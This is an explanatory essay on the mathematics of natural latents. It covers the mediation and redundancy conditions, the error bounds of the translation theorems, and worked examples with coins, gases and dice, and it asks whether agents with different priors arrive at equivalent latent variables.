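# Do agents with different priors find the same natural latents?

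## Natural latents and three ways in which agents can differ

A natural latent is a variable that accounts for all the dependence between two or more parts of the world and that an observer can work out from any one of those parts. The usual example is the temperature of a gas. Samples from opposite ends of a tank resemble each other because the gas has a single temperature, and a sample from either end is enough to find it. In *Natural Latents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) proved that if two agents make the same predictions about the parts, and both have models that explain the dependence between them, then a natural latent in one agent's model translates into the other's. They had in mind people from different cultures, humans and AI systems, and scientists before and after a change of theory. But agents who start from different beliefs generally make different predictions, so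 the theorem's implications for them are much less clear.

Wentworth and Lorell developed the theory in public, mostly on the forum LessWrong. In November 2023 they published rules for reasoning with diagrams of probabilistic dependence, in *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, and by the end of December they had used them in the first full statement of the theory, *Natural Latents: The Math*. A plain-language companion, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, followed in March 2024. That June they posted a counterexample to an extension of the theorem they had hoped to prove. A draft of the paper is dated 17 March 2025, and the September 2025 version states the theorem more cleanly.

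### Observables, latents and predictions

The agents in this theory are Bayesian. Each starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possibility before any data come in, and revises those probabilities by the rules of probability as it learns. They are usually called Alice and Bob.

The *observables* are the variables that both agents make predictions about, such as the results of 2,000 coin flips. The theory needs at least two, X1 and X2, which could be the first thousand flips and the second thousand. The *division of the observables* is how the agents split the data into X1 and X2, and Alice and Bob must use the same division. A *latent*, written Λ, is a variable in an agent's model that the agent does not observe, such as the coin's bias (its long-run share of heads). Formally, *The Math* treats a latent as a rule that assigns a probability to each value of Λ for each possible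 state of the observables. For the bias, that rule is the posterior distribution given the flips.

An agent's *predictive distribution* is the distribution it assigns to the observables after averaging over its latents. If Alice thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, she gives probability 1/2 to heads on the first flip and 1/3 to heads on both of the first two. Someone certain that the coin is fair also gives 1/2 to heads on the first flip, but 1/4 to heads on both.

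*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. A flip of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a flip of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47. The *conditional entropy* H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, after one learns X, and it is zero exactly when X determines Y. *Mutual information* is the number of bits by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another.

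Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if learning one of them does not change the prediction of the other when the third is already known. Flips of a coin with unknown bias are dependent, because a head makes it more likely that the coin favours heads. Once the bias is known, the flips are independent.

The *KL divergence* from a distribution P to a distribution Q is the expected number of bits of evidence for P over Q when P is true:

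D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂ [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

If a coin is fair, each flip gives on average 0.21 bits of evidence against the hypothesis that it lands heads with probability 3/4. If that hypothesis is true instead, each flip gives on average 0.19 bits of evidence against fairness. The divergence therefore depends on the order of the two distributions. It is infinite if Q gives probability zero to an outcome in the *support* of P, the set of outcomes to which P gives probability greater than zero.

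### Mediation and redundancy

A latent satisfies *mediation* if the observables are independent of each other once the latent is known:

P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) · P(X2 | Λ)

Such a latent is a *mediator*. It satisfies *redundancy* if each observable alone determines it, so that there are functions f1 and f2 with

Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1,

and it is then a *redund*. A natural latent does both. *The Concepts* has a good phrase for the combination: the latent carries "all and only" the information that the parts share. Mediation supplies the "all", since nothing shared is left over, and redundancy the "only", since nothing in the latent is peculiar to one part.

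In the gas example, let X1 and X2 be the exact positions and velocities of the molecules in two chunks of a gas at thermal equilibrium, some distance apart in a fixed container. Temperature satisfies mediation because the molecules' motion is chaotic enough that an observer who knows the temperature learns almost nothing more about one chunk from the details of the other. It satisfies redundancy because each chunk contains so many molecules that the observer can estimate the temperature very precisely from either one alone. The distance matters because molecules in adjacent chunks collide across the boundary, which creates correlations that temperature does not account for.

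Wentworth and Lorell use a photograph of a bicycle to illustrate redundancy on its own. The observables are the pixel values in small patches of the picture, and the bicycle's colour is a redund to the extent that any one patch reveals it. Whether colour is also a mediator depends on what else the patches share. If the photographer underexposed the picture, every patch is darker than it should be, and colour alone does not explain this shared darkness.

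Mediation can also hold where redundancy fails. Given the bias of a coin, three flips are independent, but one flip gives very little information about the bias. *The Concepts* argues that three single flips have no natural latent at all. Any candidate would have to follow from the first flip, so it could hold at most one bit, and in effect it would have to be the first flip. But the first flip cannot be determined from the other two, and knowing it does not make them independent. If each observable is instead a batch of five hundred flips, the bias becomes a reasonable candidate again, because each batch gives a decent estimate of it.

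A natural latent depends on how the observables are divided, so the same physical system can have different natural latents under different divisions. An example is a pair of pistons that push against each other and contain different gases. Between distant chunks of gas inside one piston, temperature and pressure together form a natural latent. Between the two pistons, only pressure does, because the gases can have different temperatures while their pressures balance.

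### Errors in bits

Hardly any real example meets the two conditions exactly. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) gives an example in which a little noise breaks them. Let X1 be a fair random bit and X2 a copy of it. The bit is then an exact natural latent. If a fresh random bit replaces the copy one time in a hundred, the observables still have 0.955 bits of mutual information, but every combination of values becomes possible, and no variable that carries any information can be computed with certainty from X1 alone and also from X2 alone. A theory of exact natural latents would apply to almost nothing, which is why Wentworth and Lorell allow some error in each condition.

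The *mediation error* is the KL divergence from the agent's actual distribution to the one that would hold if the latent did make the observables independent:

D( P(X1, X2, Λ) ‖ P(Λ) · P(X1 | Λ) · P(X2 | Λ) )

With two observables, this equals the mutual information between X1 and X2 given Λ. The *redundancy error* for each observable is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing only that observable, H(Λ | X1) or H(Λ | X2). A latent is natural to within ε bits if none of these quantities exceeds ε.

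*The Math* used a weaker form of redundancy, and some later posts keep it. The error in this form is the number of bits X2 adds about Λ once X1 is known, and the same with X1 and X2 swapped. This allows the latent to include irrelevant noise. For example, a variable that combines a coin's bias with the rainfall in Honolulu on a particular day would pass, since neither batch of flips adds anything about the rainfall. The variable would fail the entropy version, because the flips don't reveal the rainfall.

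Wentworth and Lorell compute one redundancy error in full. An agent, Carol, has a uniform prior over a coin's bias. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median (in effect, which side came up more often), then flips it another 1,000 times. Seeing only the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. A rough estimate shows why. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only if the bias lies within 0.03 of one half. That band holds about 6 per cent of Carol's prior, and inside it the uncertainty is roughly one bit.

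The median is therefore a good redund. But it is a poor mediator, because two batches with the same median still share a great deal of information about exactly how biased the coin is. The bias mediates perfectly, but *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) shows that its redundancy error, in the weaker form, settles at about half a bit however long the runs are. A second run of equal length always halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information about the bias. This is small compared with what a long run reveals. Under the entropy version, a bias stated to unlimited precision fails outright because no finite run of flips determines all of its digits, so one has to round it. For two Gaussian observables with a correlation close to one, the best compromise between the two errors leaves each at about a fifth of a bit, so a claim that a latent is "approximately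 natural" should always state the size of its errors.

That number also depends on the predictor's prior, even when the coin, the division and the definition of the median stay the same. Carol's 0.058 bits come from her uniform prior. If she were certain that the coin was fair, she would learn nothing about the first median from the second batch, and the error would be close to a full bit. If she had ruled out every bias between 0.4 and 0.6, the error would be practically zero.

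### What "different priors" can mean

Two agents can have different priors in at least three senses, and these have quite different consequences for natural latents. Carol's case alone therefore does not show that natural latents simply vary with the prior.

In the mildest case, the agents make *the same predictions with different latents*. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) describes an Alice who models a series of numbers as rolls of one biased die, and a Bob who models the same numbers with a large and messy neural network. Whenever they try to arrange a bet, their odds match. In a classical example, the match is perfect. Alice has a uniform prior over the bias of a coin. Bob has no notion of a bias. He imagines an urn with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails", and supposes that each flip draws a ball at random and puts it back along with another of the same kind. After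 k heads in n flips, both give probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next flip, so they assign the same probability to every possible sequence. No experiment on the flips could tell their models apart. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this kind of situation famous for scientific theories.

In a more ordinary sense, agents differ when they have *different priors over the same hypotheses*. Suppose Alice and Bob both believe in a bias, but Bob's prior is concentrated around one half, as if he had already seen 49 heads and 49 tails before Alice started counting. After 7 heads in 10 flips, Alice gives heads a probability of 0.67 on the next flip and Bob gives it 0.52. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, they give it 0.70 and 0.68. The gap keeps shrinking as data accumulate, but after any finite number of flips their distributions over all future flips still differ.

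After a good deal of shared evidence, those two agents make *predictions that are close but not equal*. This can also happen for other reasons, for instance if Bob computes his probabilities less accurately than Alice does. We can measure closeness by KL divergence or by the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any single event. For one flip of the two coins compared earlier, the total variation distance is 0.25. Two distributions can be close by one measure and far apart by another, and the choice of measure matters a good deal for natural latents.

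The main theorem assumes that Alice and Bob give exactly the same probability to every state of X1 and X2, though they may disagree as much as they like about everything else in the world. The informal accounts are somewhat looser. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* asks only that the odds be "roughly the same", but the theorem doesn't cover predictions that are merely close. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell showed that agents whose predictions are within a small KL divergence of each other can have natural latents whose content is not even approximately the same. Whether agents with different priors find the same natural latents therefore depends on the two cases that the theorem leaves out: agents whose predictions differ until evidence brings them together, and agents whose predictions are close but not equal.

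## Why agents who predict alike can translate natural latents

Two agents can make identical predictions and have latents that explain all the dependence between the observables, yet those latents may not translate into each other. For example, Alice and Bob each predict two flips of the same coin. Alice believes that a quarter of all coins have tails on both sides and that the rest land heads with probability 2/3. Bob believes the same with heads and tails swapped. Both assign probability 1/3 to two heads, 1/3 to two tails and 1/6 to each mixed result. Each agent's latent is the coin's type, which satisfies mediation because the flips are independent given the type.

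Yet knowing Bob's latent removes little of the uncertainty about Alice's. If Bob's coin is double-headed, both flips landed heads, so Alice's coin is not double-tailed. If Bob's coin is ordinary, Alice's is double-tailed with probability 1/3. Alice's latent has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and an average of 0.69 bits remains for someone who knows Bob's.

Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can rule this out. They assume that she and Bob have the same predictive distribution over X1 and X2, and that each one's latent mediates between X1 and X2. Alice does not know which latent Bob uses, so she wants a guarantee that hers is a function of any latent he could have under these assumptions. She can have that guarantee exactly when her latent is also a redund. The latent in the double-tailed coin example is not a redund, because a head on the first flip rules out the double-tailed coin but a tail leaves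 it at even odds.

### A mediator determines every redund

The argument relies mainly on Theorem 1, which concerns a mediator Λ and a redund R over the same observables. If Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and X1 and X2 each determine R, then Λ determines R. Roughly, X1 and X2 share information only through Λ, so R, which is present in both, must also be present in Λ.

The proof for the exact case uses the fact that R is a redund, so there are functions f1 and f2 with R = f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1. Given any value λ of the mediator, X1 and X2 are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too. For any value r, let p be the probability that R = r given λ. The probability that both functions give r is p, because they are always equal, and it is also p², because they are independent. So p = p², which means that p is 0 or 1. R therefore has only one possible value given λ, so R is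 a function of the mediator.

In the application, R is Alice's latent and Λ is Bob's, so they belong to different models. Bob may have no concept that corresponds to R, but he can still compute f1(X1) and f2(X2) from the observables. Alice is certain that the two results agree. Bob assigns the same probabilities to the observables as she does, so he is certain of it too. This is the only step of the exact proof that uses the equality of their predictions, and the rest of the argument takes place inside Bob's model.

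The argument needs two observables. With only one, X1, there is no dependence to explain, so every latent counts as a mediator, even a constant. Any function of X1 counts as a redund, and a constant does not determine a function that varies.

### How the errors add up

The approximate version replaces "Λ determines R" with a bound on how uncertain R remains once Λ is known. Write I(X1; X2 | Λ) for the mutual information between X1 and X2 given Λ, which is the mediation error. Then

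H(R | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(R | X1) + H(R | X2)

The remaining uncertainty is at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors. The derivation takes two steps. First, split the uncertainty about R given Λ into the part that X1 would remove and the part that it would leave:

H(R | Λ) = I(R; X1 | Λ) + H(R | Λ, X1)

The last term is at most H(R | X1), because knowing Λ as well cannot increase the uncertainty on average. Next, bound the other term. X1 has at least as much information about R and X2 together as it has about R alone, so

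I(R; X1 | Λ) ≤ I(X2; X1 | Λ) + I(R; X1 | Λ, X2)

The first term on the right is the mediation error. The second is at most H(R | X2), the uncertainty about R that remains after seeing X2. Adding the pieces gives the bound. If all three errors are zero, H(R | Λ) is also zero, which is the exact theorem.

A LessWrong post, *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, proves the theorem in this algebraic style. Wentworth and Lorell use diagrams instead. They start with the diagram in which Λ points to X1 and X2, which holds to within the mediation error. They then attach a copy of R to each of X1 and X2, and show that each attachment adds at most the corresponding redundancy error. In the finished diagram, Λ stands between two copies of R, which is possible only if Λ determines R. They state the bound as ε_med + 2ε_red, where ε_red is the larger of the two redundancy errors.

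Every term on the right-hand side involves the observables and only one of the agents' latents, so the bound holds no matter how Alice's and Bob's latents are related beyond the data. For readers who object to putting two agents' private latents into one probability distribution, the LessWrong post suggests replacing the random variables with particular values, and entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. The derivation still works with almost no changes.

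When a latent R has discrete values, a small H(R | Λ) implies that some function of Λ equals R with high probability. A footnote in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether a small conditional entropy implies this. Entropy is the average of log₂(1/p) over the possible values, so it is at least log₂(1/p) for the most probable value, which is at least 1.44 times the total probability of the other values. If H(R | Λ) is ε bits, then guessing the most probable value of R given Λ is wrong at most 0.7ε of the time.

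The reverse does not hold, because rare events can make the conditional entropy large even when a guess based on Λ is almost always right. Suppose that Λ gives the right value of R 99 times in 100, and that in the remaining case R could equally well be any of 2^1000 values. The conditional entropy of R given Λ is then about 10 bits.

### The coin, worked through

Carol's two batches of 1,000 flips illustrate the bound. The mediator is the bias, and the redund is the side that came up more often in the first batch. Mediation holds exactly because the batches are independent given the bias. The first batch determines its own majority side, so one redundancy error is also zero. The only remaining error is the uncertainty about the first batch's majority side after seeing the second batch.

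Under Carol's uniform prior, every number of heads from 0 to 1,000 in the second batch is equally likely. For each of these 1,001 numbers, Wentworth and Lorell compute the probability that the first batch had a majority of heads, take the entropy of that yes-or-no question, and average the results. If the second batch has 520 heads, for example, the probability is about 0.82, which leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty. If it has 600 heads, almost no uncertainty is left. The average is the 0.058 bits given earlier for Carol's median.

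The bound ε_med + 2ε_red is then 0 + 2 × 0.058, so the bias determines the majority side to within about 0.12 bits. This bound counts the redundancy error twice, although one of the two redundancy errors is zero. Keeping them separate, as in the inequality above, gives a tighter bound of 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave it to the reader to show that 0.058 bits is enough.

We can also compare the bounds with the true value. Someone who knows the bias is uncertain about the majority side only because of chance in the first batch. Someone who has seen only the second batch must also allow for chance in that batch, which doubles the variance. This widens the range of biases for which the majority is in doubt by a factor of √2, and the average uncertainty grows in about the same proportion. Knowing the bias therefore leaves about 0.058/√2 ≈ 0.041 bits of uncertainty, and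 someone who guessed the majority side from the bias would be wrong about 1.3 per cent of the time. The sharper bound is about 40 per cent above the true value, and the published bound is nearly three times the true value.

The translation goes only one way. The bias determines the majority side, but the majority side is a single bit, which is too little information to recover the bias. This is to be expected when a redund is a poor mediator.

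### More observables, and noisy latents

With more than two observables, the theorem requires redundancy over only two of them. A latent that makes all the observables independent of each other also makes any pair independent, so Alice can use the pair with the smallest redundancy errors.

Merging observables first often helps. For 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the second 500 as the other. Merging cannot make either error worse, because the merged observable contains everything that its members did, and any dependence among those members no longer counts towards the mediation error. Alice's guarantee also then covers more versions of Bob, because every latent that mediates between all the single rolls mediates between the two halves, but not the other way round.

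The theorem also has an older version for the weaker form of redundancy, under which Alice's latent could combine a coin's bias with the rainfall in Honolulu. Bob's model of the coin cannot possibly determine the rainfall, so the conclusion has to be weaker too. Once Bob knows his own latent, the observables can tell him almost nothing more about Alice's:

I(R; X1, X2 | Λ) ≤ mediation error + the two weak redundancy errors

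This version also assumes that the two latents are independent given the observables. Without this assumption, one step of the proof would fail, because it needs the weak redundancy errors to stay small when Λ is also known. Learning a third variable can make two independent variables dependent. For instance, if R were the sum of X2 and some private noise of Bob's, X2 might carry no information about R until we learned the noise. The assumption rules out this kind of hidden dependence.

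One can always strip the noise from an exact noisy natural latent and keep a latent that the observables determine, so the noisy latent contains nothing new. It is much harder to determine whether this also works for approximate natural latents, with errors of a similar size. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but one step turned out to be invalid. They announced a new proof about a year later. The theorems for latents that meet the entropy version of redundancy do not depend on this result.

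### The smallest mediator and the largest redund

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so Theorem 1 applies to it in two ways.

A natural latent is a redund, so every other mediator determines it. In this sense it is the smallest mediator. For example, a complete record of the molecules between two distant chunks of gas would explain the dependence between the chunks, as the temperature does. The record contains far more information than the temperature, but it must also determine the temperature.

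Because a natural latent is a mediator, it determines every other redund, so it is also the largest redund. For example, an observer can find out from either chunk whether the gas is hotter than 50°C, and this also follows from the temperature.

If two latents over the same distribution are both natural, each determines the other, so they are the same variable under different labels, like temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If every mediation and redundancy error is at most ε bits, each latent leaves at most 3ε bits of uncertainty about the other. For latents that hold 20 bits each, with errors of 0.01 bits, that is at most 0.03 bits of uncertainty, which is a close match. For latents that hold half a bit, with errors of 0.2 bits, the bound guarantees nothing because it is 0.6 bits, more than either latent holds.

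The words "smallest" and "largest" can also refer to entropy. A redund is a function of X1 that X2 determines, so it cannot hold more bits than X1 and X2 share. A mediator has to carry everything they share, so it cannot hold fewer. In the exact case this gives

H(any redund) ≤ I(X1; X2) ≤ H(any mediator)

and an exact natural latent holds exactly I(X1; X2) bits. The two coin flips at the start of this section have only 0.08 bits of mutual information. Every combination of results is possible, so the only redunds are constants, with zero bits. Alice's mediator has 0.81 bits, and so does Bob's. There is no variable on which their models have to meet.

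*Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* shows how the two senses of "largest" and "smallest" are related. For redunds they coincide. Let Z be the redund with the most entropy and Y any other. The pair (Z, Y) is also a redund, since each observable determines both parts, so it cannot have more entropy than Z alone. Z therefore determines Y. For mediators, the argument requires that some mediator be a function of all the others. If one exists, the mediator with the least entropy is equivalent to it. None exists in the two-flip example, because it would have to be a function of each flip alone, and only constants are functions of each flip alone. These results are useful in practice because it is easier to search for a variable with the most or least entropy than to compare it with every possible alternative.

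The post also claims that an approximate natural latent exists exactly when the largest redund and the smallest mediator have nearly the same entropy. This is wrong as stated, with redunds that satisfy their condition exactly. For the random bit and its slightly noisy copy, the only exact redunds are constants and every mediator has at least 0.955 bits, so the gap is nearly as large as possible. But the original bit is an approximate natural latent, because it mediates exactly and someone who sees only the copy has 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it.

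*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies these corollaries to Alice's biased die and Bob's neural network. If a researcher finds activations in the network that mediate between two batches of rolls and that one can estimate well from either batch, those activations must be approximately equivalent to what Alice calls the bias. Activations that one can estimate from either batch but that do not mediate may contain less information than the bias. For example, they might encode only how often the die shows a 1 or a 2, which Alice can compute from the bias but which is not enough to recover it.

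Wentworth and Lorell also suggest that the corollaries may explain why different systems would arrive at natural latents. A system that predicts one part of the world from another and has little room for intermediate results has a reason to keep the smallest mediator. A system that must not depend on any single input has a reason to track the largest redund. This is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition, without proof. Their theorems guarantee that Bob's latent contains the information in Alice's, but he might never use that information as a separate concept.

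### Why only natural latents give the guarantee

Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X1 and X2, and that each one's latent mediates between X1 and X2. By Theorem 2, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever such latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The "if" half is the first corollary. It holds because Alice's natural latent is a redund, Bob's latent is a mediator, and mediators determine redunds. The bound depends only on Alice's redundancy errors and Bob's mediation error, so any redund of Alice's translates into Bob's model, even one that explains very little of the dependence between the two observables. If that redund is also a mediator, as a natural latent is, it captures everything they share.

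The "only if" half follows from letting Bob choose X1 itself as his latent. X1 trivially mediates between X1 and X2, because once X1 is known, X2 adds no information about it. If Alice's guarantee covers every mediator, it covers this one, so her latent must be a function of X1. Bob could equally have chosen X2, so her latent must also be a function of X2. Together, these two facts are the redundancy condition, and since her latent mediates by assumption, it is natural.

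The two conditions allow Bob to use a model whose only latent is a copy of half the data. One might want to exclude such a model, since it explains hardly anything, but Alice has asked for a guarantee that covers every Bob. If she knew more about how Bob builds his models, a condition weaker than redundancy might be enough. Wentworth and Lorell therefore describe their conditions as the most general "absent further constraints".

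The theorem does not imply that a latent that translates must be natural. If Alice and Bob both believed in double-tailed coins, their latents would match perfectly, but the type of coin would still not be a redund. The match would depend on which Bob she had. Her latent fails for the Bob who believes in double-headed coins, and also for the Bob who uses the first flip as his latent. If that flip is a head, he knows that her coin is not double-tailed, but if it is a tail, he has a full bit of uncertainty about whether it is, so on average he is missing half a bit.

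This half of the theorem also holds approximately. If Alice's latent has at most δ bits of uncertainty given any exact mediator, then its redundancy errors (its uncertainty given X1 alone and given X2 alone) are also at most δ. Conversely, if both redundancy errors are at most δ and Bob's latent mediates exactly, then Alice's latent has at most 2δ bits of uncertainty given Bob's, so the two halves match to within a factor of two.

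The guarantee is most valuable when nobody can inspect the other model, and Wentworth and Lorell's best example is a future scientific theory. Suppose an old theory predicts two parts of the world correctly, and its successor makes the same predictions and accounts for all the dependence between the two parts. Any natural latent of the old theory over those parts is then a function of the new theory's latents, however strange those may be. A physicist who measured temperature before there was a good theory of molecules could have checked, from the data and her own model alone, that temperature would be a function of the latents in any such later theory.

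## What the translation theorem assumes and what "equivalent" means

A later theory that divides the data into different parts, or leaves some of the dependence between the parts unexplained, can match the physicist's predictions exactly and still contain nothing that corresponds to temperature. Defining what it means for a variable in her model to be a function of a variable in someone else's also takes some care, because neither model contains both variables.

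### The agents must divide the data in the same way

Suppose Alice and Bob both observe four bits (U, U, V, V), where U and V are independent fair coin flips. They agree that each of the strings 0000, 0011, 1100 and 1111 has probability 1/4.

Alice puts the first and third bits in X1 and the second and fourth in X2. Each part is then a copy of the pair (U, V), so the pair is an exact natural latent that holds two bits. Bob puts the first two bits in X1 and the last two in X2. His parts, (U, U) and (V, V), are independent, so only a constant can be computed both from X1 alone and from X2 alone. A constant also mediates between independent parts, so Bob's natural latent is a constant, which leaves two bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

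Neither Alice nor Bob has made a mistake. The theorem does not apply because Bob's constant mediates between his own parts but not between Alice's. Over Alice's division, its mediation error is two bits, which equals the uncertainty it leaves about her latent. Other divisions give other natural latents. For example, if X1 is the first bit and X2 is the remaining three, the natural latent is U alone.

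Wentworth and Lorell explicitly assume that both agents divide the observables into the same parts. They usually picture these parts as separate regions of space or time, though the mathematics does not require this, and they give no rule for choosing among divisions. The probabilities of the four bits do not favour Alice's division over Bob's, which matters for any claim that natural latents are objective.

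Bob does not have to care about Alice's division of the bits, as long as his latent mediates over it. If his latent makes all four single bits independent, it also makes any two groups of them independent. Such a latent must determine both U and V, and Alice can translate into it however she groups the bits. Translation is therefore more likely to work if Bob's latent explains the dependence among single bits than if it explains only the dependence between large blocks.

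For some data, the choice of division hardly matters. Every roll of a die plays the same role, so Alice can compare the first 500 rolls with the last 500 while Bob compares the odd-numbered rolls with the even-numbered ones, and both can use the die's bias.

The size of the parts still matters. Wentworth and Lorell prefer two batches of 500 rolls to 1,000 single rolls because the error bound they proved grows with the number of observables. Small parts also make redundancy harder to satisfy. Any 999 of the rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias, which is enough for the weaker form, but the entropy version would require a single roll to reveal the bias, and no single roll can.

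For example, suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 40 or 60 per cent, with both equally likely, and the latent is which one it is. One flip leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the latent. If the observables are single flips, the theorem's bound on how much another agent's mediator might miss about the latent is 1.94 bits, more than the one bit the latent contains. A batch of 500 flips leaves about 0.00001 bits of uncertainty, and if the observables are two such batches, the bound falls to about 0.00003 bits.

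### The other agent must explain all of the dependence

Now suppose Bob divides the four bits as Alice does, but has U as his only latent. He leaves one bit of dependence between the parts unexplained, V, and his latent misses exactly one bit of hers. In general, for each bit of dependence Bob leaves unexplained, his latents can miss up to one bit of Alice's natural latent. At the extreme, he might have no latents and just store a table with the probability of every combination of X1 and X2. He would predict as well as Alice does, but his model would have no latent for her to translate hers into.

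Wentworth and Lorell justify the requirement by saying that people who build generative models (models of how the data arise) typically aim for a full explanation. But many good predictors are built without that aim. For example, a forecaster may only want to predict X2 from X1, without explaining what produced them.

However, many forecasters meet the requirement without trying. Suppose Bob computes a summary of X1 and then predicts X2 from the summary alone. If his prediction is the same as the one he would make from all of X1, the summary is a mediator, since X1 adds nothing about X2 once he has the summary.

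The Bob who imagined an urn is an example. After 1,000 draws, the contents of his urn are all he needs to predict the next 1,000, so they mediate between the two batches. They also determine which side came up more often in the first batch, so he can recover Carol's median from them exactly.

His success depends on how the flips are divided. If X1 is the odd-numbered flips and X2 the even-numbered ones, the contents of the urn at any one moment no longer mediate between them. After the last draw, for instance, the contents fix the total number of heads, so more heads among the odd flips would mean fewer among the even ones. Whether any agent has explained "all" the dependence therefore depends on how the data are divided.

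Mediation is a condition on the agent's model, not on the physical system. X1 and X2 must be independent given Bob's latent, according to his own probabilities. The real flips might influence each other in ways that he and Alice both overlook, and the translation between their latents would still work.

### Two private latents in one distribution

The claim that Bob's latent leaves some uncertainty about Alice's requires joint probabilities for the two latents, which neither agent has. In the March 2025 draft of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell describe what the two models specify. Both models give the observables the same distribution. Alice's model has a rule for the probability of her latent given the observables, and Bob can add her latent to his own model by copying that rule. But the models don't specify how the two latents relate to each other once the observables are fixed.

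This gap can undermine the version of the theorem for noisy latents. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let Alice's and Bob's latents each be a private fair coin flip, independent of the data. Each latent mediates, and each meets the weaker form of redundancy because neither observable gives any information about it. Now suppose the two flips match whenever X1 is 0 and differ whenever X1 is 1. This is consistent with both models, since each flip on its own is still fair whatever the data are. But anyone who sees both flips can work out X1, so Alice's latent adds a full bit of information about the data to Bob's, when according to the theorem it should add none.

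The assumption that the latents are independent given the observables rules out such cases, because it means that they are linked only through the data:

P(X, Λ_A, Λ_B) = P(X) · P(Λ_A | X) · P(Λ_B | X)

Alice can always make this true by discarding her latent and drawing a new value from its distribution given the observables, using random bits that nobody else has. The new latent has the same joint distribution with the observables as the original, so it meets the same conditions to the same accuracy.

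The replacement may not be the variable she had in mind, though. If her latent was the actual temperature of the gas, the replacement is only a guess at that temperature based on the data. If Bob also had the actual temperature in mind, their original latents agreed exactly, even beyond the precision that measurements of the two chunks could reveal, and the replacement loses that exact agreement.

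None of this is necessary when the observables determine Alice's latent. Once the data are fixed, her latent has only one possible value, so it is independent of Bob's. If the data only approximately determine her latent, the two latents share at most H(Λ_A | X) bits of information given the data, which is no more than the redundancy error in the entropy version. The September 2025 version of the theorem therefore needs no assumption about how the latents are linked. Bob's latent can be arbitrarily noisy, since only Alice's has to follow from the data.

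### Three meanings of "equivalent"

In the strictest sense, two latents are equivalent if each is a function of the other, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Wentworth and Lorell call such latents isomorphic.

The March 2025 draft uses a looser sense, in which two latents are equivalent if they carry *the same information about the observables*, so that once we know one, the other adds no information about the data. The draft illustrates the difference by adding an unrelated coin flip to a natural latent, which the weaker form of redundancy allows. If Alice's latent is the temperature and her own coin flip, and Bob's is the temperature and his, the two are equivalent in this sense. But neither is a function of the other, because knowing Bob's latent leaves one bit of uncertainty about Alice's coin.

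An identity shows how the strict and loose senses are related. For latents A and B,

H(A | B) = I(A; X | B) + H(A | B, X)

The left-hand side is the uncertainty about A once we know B. The first term on the right is the part that the data would resolve, and the second is the noise that would remain even if we knew the data. The first term is zero when A and B carry the same information about the observables. If the data also determine A, the second term is zero too, so A is a function of B. The two senses are therefore the same for latents that the data determine.

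In practice, the third sense usually applies. Two latents are *approximately isomorphic* if each has only a small conditional entropy given the other. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* claims this kind of uniqueness. Conditional entropy is an average, so it can be small even when the latents differ in a rare but important way. Suppose that one tank of gas in 1,000 has a fault that is visible from either end. Alice's latent is the temperature together with whether the tank is faulty, and Bob's is the temperature alone. Bob's latent leaves only 0.011 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, so the two are approximately isomorphic. But Bob has no concept of the fault, which would matter if faulty tanks explode.

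All three senses concern only whether a translation exists, not how to find it or whether it is easy to compute. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, and which parts of the world those latents are defined over.

### Whether the noise can always be removed

A *stochastic* natural latent satisfies the weaker form of redundancy, and a *deterministic* one satisfies the entropy version. Every deterministic natural latent is also stochastic, because a variable's mutual information with the data cannot exceed its entropy. Some stochastic natural latents are not deterministic, as the added coin flip shows.

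The deterministic definition gives a cleaner theorem, which assumes nothing about how the latents are linked. Stochastic natural latents are easier to find in a dataset, according to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, because one can search for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. They also include quantities such as the exact bias of a coin. If every stochastic natural latent had a deterministic counterpart that was nearly as good, Alice could use the cleaner theorem while losing only noise.

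When the conditions hold exactly, the counterpart is easy to construct. Alice replaces the value of her latent with the probability distribution she assigns to it after seeing X1. Exact redundancy means that X2 would have given her the same distribution, so she can compute the new variable from either part. The new variable still mediates, because everything else in the old latent was noise unrelated to the data. With small errors this construction fails, because the distributions she gets from X1 and from X2 are close but not identical, which makes them different values of the new variable. She has to group similar distributions together, and it is hard to show that she can always do this without greatly increasing the errors.

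A reader of the 2025 post gave the example of a bathroom whose temperature affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether the person inside has goosebumps. Someone who sees both can't tell the exact temperature, but may be able to tell whether it is above or below the point at which both change. That coarser variable would be the deterministic counterpart. Another reader pointed out that the example works only if the fog and the goosebumps change at about the same temperature.

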